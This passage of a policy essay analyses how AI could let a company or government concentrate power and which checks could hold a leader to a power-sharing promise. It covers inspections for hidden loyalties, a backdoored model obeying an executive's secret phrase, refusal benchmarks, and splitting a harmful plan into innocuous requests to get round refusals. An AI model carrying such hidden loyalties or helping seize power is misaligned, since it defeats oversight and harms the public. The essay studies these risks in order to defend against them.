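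Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no standard method of testing. The companies can therefore choose their own auditors. The four layers of control are meant to catch AI that misbehaves, so they would not stop a company or a president from using obedient AI to overrule everyone else.

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal policy. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in an interview quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He added that a lead would help the government deal with AI's dangers on behalf of Americans. Unlike Amodei in 2024, he did not offer other countries a share. The force's other members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior defence official,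 according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Trump chose them for their government posts, so they are poorly placed to restrain him.

The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). By 16 October it had started work and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Justice Department then set up its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that prosecutors may have to notify it before they bring charges in cases involving AI. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it also gives a few officials a chance to intervene in any case against a developer.

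On 3 December the signatories met Clayton's force and accepted some deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines, but the accord has no penalty for missing them.

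Some critics oppose both a leader and wide distribution because they don't want anyone to build superintelligence. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban it, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, wants companies to stop training new leading models while governments negotiate an international agreement with China. He says this would take power "out of industry leaders' hands". It would give some of that power to the officials who enforced the ban. But Congress could question those officials, cut their budget or abolish their agency, while nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has comparable power over either company's board.

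## What a credible handover of AI-based power would need

In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed a rule for people who gather power for a good cause: "Do not conquer what you cannot defend." He does not object to all centralisation, but he worries that uniting people behind a good leader makes them stronger against outsiders without making them safer from ambitious insiders. In one of his parables, neighbouring peoples join a wise king's realm, and then a rival noble poisons the king and takes all of it. If the kingdoms had stayed separate, the poisoner would have gained only one. Habryka wants anyone who plans to gather power to explain how they will protect it from corruption and enemies, and he does not accept "good people will be in charge" as an answer.

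Habryka (2026), in *Let goodness conquer all that it can defend*, warns against treating innocence as the highest virtue, because people who refuse power leave the hard choices to others. He thinks good institutions can last, as American democracy has for almost 250 years, but that they take far more work than founders expect. He says OpenAI's bylaws and its promise to help a careful rival failed almost immediately, and he considers the lack of full-time directors at OpenAI one of the AI safety movement's worst mistakes. He wants the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to work full-time and to be able to act if they notice something wrong.

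Habryka's main example is the colonisation of North America, which he thinks was worth it despite the atrocities he lists. Commenters objected that this lets the winners judge their own conquest. One imagined AI systems that had replaced most of humanity and then polled themselves on whether they preferred the result. Trillions of them might say yes, but that would not justify what they had done. Habryka replied to a similar objection that we can compare societies by asking people which they would rather live in. This is a fair way to compare places to live, but it doesn't settle whether anyone was entitled to create one by force. The objection matters for AI because a coalition that had overruled everyone could also shape the opinions of the people who later judged it, so its judges would have to be in place before the coalition took power.

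The rule against taking more power than necessary is also hard to apply in practice, because hardly any leader believes he is doing so. A scattered group is not always safer either. The Spanish conquered Mexico partly by setting its peoples against one another.

### Who could enforce a promise

Habryka wants leaders to defend their power against rivals, successors and corruption. A leader with a decisive lead in AI could defend it against everyone, including the people he had promised to share it with. The handover is real only if those people can defend their share against him. Someone outside his control must be able to find out that he is breaking his promise, and must be able and willing to punish him for it.

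Any of these conditions can fail even when others are met. Auditors under the White House accord may discover a breach but cannot punish it. Guatemala's officers had the force to restrain a president but did not want to protect his reform.

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups proposes countermeasures including training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing systems for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to advanced capabilities. All are easier to introduce before anyone has a decisive lead, but it is harder to say which would still work afterwards.

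### Sharing power from the start

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. Merging the West's projects would reduce racing between them, but regulation might achieve much of the same reduction, and competitors also have reasons to expose one another's faults. The effect on a race with China is unclear. Pooling computer chips could give the United States a longer lead and time to pause, or it could prompt China to pool its own. A single project could have better security, but it would attract more determined thieves.

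The effect of merging on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and less need to sell its best systems. It would probably also work more closely with the president. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because of this effect on power. A single project could adopt internal checks, but it could later reverse them, whereas competing companies check one another because each wants to survive.

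That argument is convincing as long as the competitors are close. Once one of them has a decisive lead, the others can no longer restrain it, so having several projects helps mainly by preventing such a lead.

A coalition tries to put several parties inside one project, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a coalition. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would ban other large training runs unless the project approved them. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models'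 weights and give each founder only a part. The plan is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which the organisation does not intend to take further.

The proposed voting rules would restrain the United States less than the switches would. It would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Under the draft, enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself.

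Selling shares could weaken the partners further. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, which would prevent the United States from making them alone, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

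Shutdown switches and split weights do not depend on anyone counting votes. But a leader could escape both by secretly building another data centre or training another model. Forethought also suspects that the United States would not accept foreign control of the switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

### A date and a judge

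Forethought treats its draft treaty as an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived.

A technical milestone is easier to dispute than a calendar date. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A government that wanted more time could point to some job that people still did better. The draft also does not specify who appoints the experts. Appointing them is not on its list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose them with its own votes.

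The draft also has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim arrangement continued, the United States would gain by stalling. A safer treaty would transfer votes automatically on the deadline, so the holder of power would need other people's consent to keep it.

Forethought modelled its plan on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Under an interim agreement of 1964, an American company held more than half the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member to 40%. The technological leader did hand power to its partners. But the Americans still needed other countries to build ground stations and send calls through the satellites, and satellite technology gave them no way to force those countries to do so. A country with a decisive lead in AI might not need comparable cooperation from others.

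### Looking for hidden loyalties

Suppose a company trains a model that behaves well in every ordinary test but obeys one executive whenever he uses a secret phrase. Inspectors who only talked to the model would have to guess the phrase. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

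Inspectors of a powerful AI project would need access to the model's weights and the record of its training. They would also need proof that the model they inspected was the one running the data centres or the army. They would have to examine every new version, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to a successor it helped to train.

Once a leader no longer needed anyone's help, he could send the inspectors home. They could report this publicly, but other people would have to force him to let them back in. Inspection is most useful while governments can still respond to a bad report by refusing to deploy the project's models, or suppliers can respond by withholding chips. Inspection also needs independent experts, and Forethought notes that a single project would leave fewer of them outside it.

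### AI that refuses

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has rules against its AI systems helping to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI has rules against its systems helping to erode civic participation. The paper also tests how 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, respond to requests for help with gaining power or taking it away.

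| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power but the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| The user takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| The user takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Sensitive requests that do not shift power | 20.3% |

The models were more cautious when more people stood to lose, but they still gave some help with most requests to take power from a society. The most cautious model refused 35.1% of all the power-related requests and the least cautious refused 1.0%, so someone planning to seize power could choose a compliant model.

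These results are only weak evidence of how the models would behave in a real coup. The researchers sent single messages that stated a goal without any method, and some were set in fiction. They also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. A model that gives general advice might still refuse a plainly illegal step, and one that refuses a blunt request might help with the same plan if it were split into harmless-looking pieces. No request came from a model's own maker, so the test does not show whether a model would refuse the people best able to misuse it.

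In a related test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) drew on more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states and asked 17 models to help with similar work. Most helped at least sometimes, and some invented details that made the original propaganda's claims more harmful.

Better training could raise these refusal rates, but a rule against illegitimate seizures of power also has to define legitimacy. If Guatemala's Congress had asked an AI to help impeach the judges who blocked land reform, an AI trained to protect courts might have refused, while one trained to obey elected legislatures might have agreed.

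The larger problem is that a developer can retrain its own model. Soldiers who refuse to fire can persuade other soldiers to join them, but a developer can replace every copy of a disobedient model at once. The rule would bind the developer only if it could not change or replace the model without outside approval, for example because other parties held some of the keys needed to run any new version.

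Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, states and businesses. They propose checks and balances among all four, but acknowledge that this requires a system of government able to distribute power. A leader with a decisive AI advantage might already have escaped that system's control.

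### Moving ownership and votes early

A company could also give away shares before it became dominant. Courts and tax authorities could uphold the transfer while they still had power over the company, and the new owners might use their votes, if they had enough, to stop it from getting too far ahead. If the company gave the public 30% of its shares while its founders kept a majority of the votes, the public would receive a large part of the profits, but the founders could outvote it on every decision.

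Income schemes have the same limitation, since the recipients gain no say over the tax or the AI. Universal basic capital would come closer to redistributing control if everyone's stake carried votes. Ordinary share ownership would be a poor starting point because it is extremely unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that American ownership of public stocks scores above 0.9 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equality and 1 means one person owns everything.

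Once someone has a decisive lead in AI, shares would be worth only as much as the courts' power to enforce them. A leader with an automated police force could cancel both votes and dividends. He might prefer to cancel only the votes, because people who still received an income would have less reason to object.

### A three-year lead

Promises can lose their force quickly, as a hypothetical coalition shows. A leading country starts with 50 units of computing power, and its partners together start with another 50, which they can shut down. The leader promises to give up its majority of votes after three years, but its computing power doubles every year while the partners' stays the same.

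Suppose there is an 80% chance that the partners would shut down their machines if the leader broke its promise. By breaking it, the leader would expect to lose 80% of the partners' share of the total computing power. Suppose also that the leader would accept a 20% loss of computing power to stay in control. It will then keep its promise only if it expects to lose more than that by breaking it.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
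|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's computing power | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Partners' computing power | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Partners' share | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Expected loss from breaking the promise | 40% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

The partners could enforce the handover after one year but not after two. By the planned date, they would have to rely on the leader's goodwill, even if everyone had been sincere when they signed.

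The partners would do better to insist that their computing power grow as fast as the leader's, which would keep the expected loss at 40%. The leader could break this rule too, but the partners would notice while they could still do serious damage. They could also ask for some of the votes each year, so that the leader never had to give up everything when it was strongest.

Equal computing power would not be enough if the leader had much better software or a hidden data centre. The partners must also be willing to act, but shutting down their machines would hurt their own economies, and the leader might offer some of them a private deal. If the chance that they would act fell from 80% to 40%, the leader's expected loss from breaking its promise would be only 20%, even with equal computing power, and it would no longer have a clear reason to keep that promise.

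| Promise | After three years, if the partners fell behind | After three years, if they kept pace |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the majority of votes | Goodwill | Partners can enforce it |
| Let outsiders inspect the models | Goodwill | Partners can enforce it for models they know about |
| Keep models that refuse to seize power | Goodwill, because the leader can retrain them | Partners can enforce it if new models need their keys |
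| Pay an income to people in every country | Goodwill | Goodwill of the leader and its partners |
| Respect the independence of countries outside the coalition | Goodwill | Goodwill of the leader and its partners |

The last two promises stay weak because the people they protect hold neither computing power nor keys. Forethought's plan would give outside countries in good standing a share of the profits and promise to respect their sovereignty. But the plan's nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population, and Forethought accepts that the plan underrepresents most people. Countries outside the coalition would have to demand keys or their own data centres while the founders still needed their cooperation.
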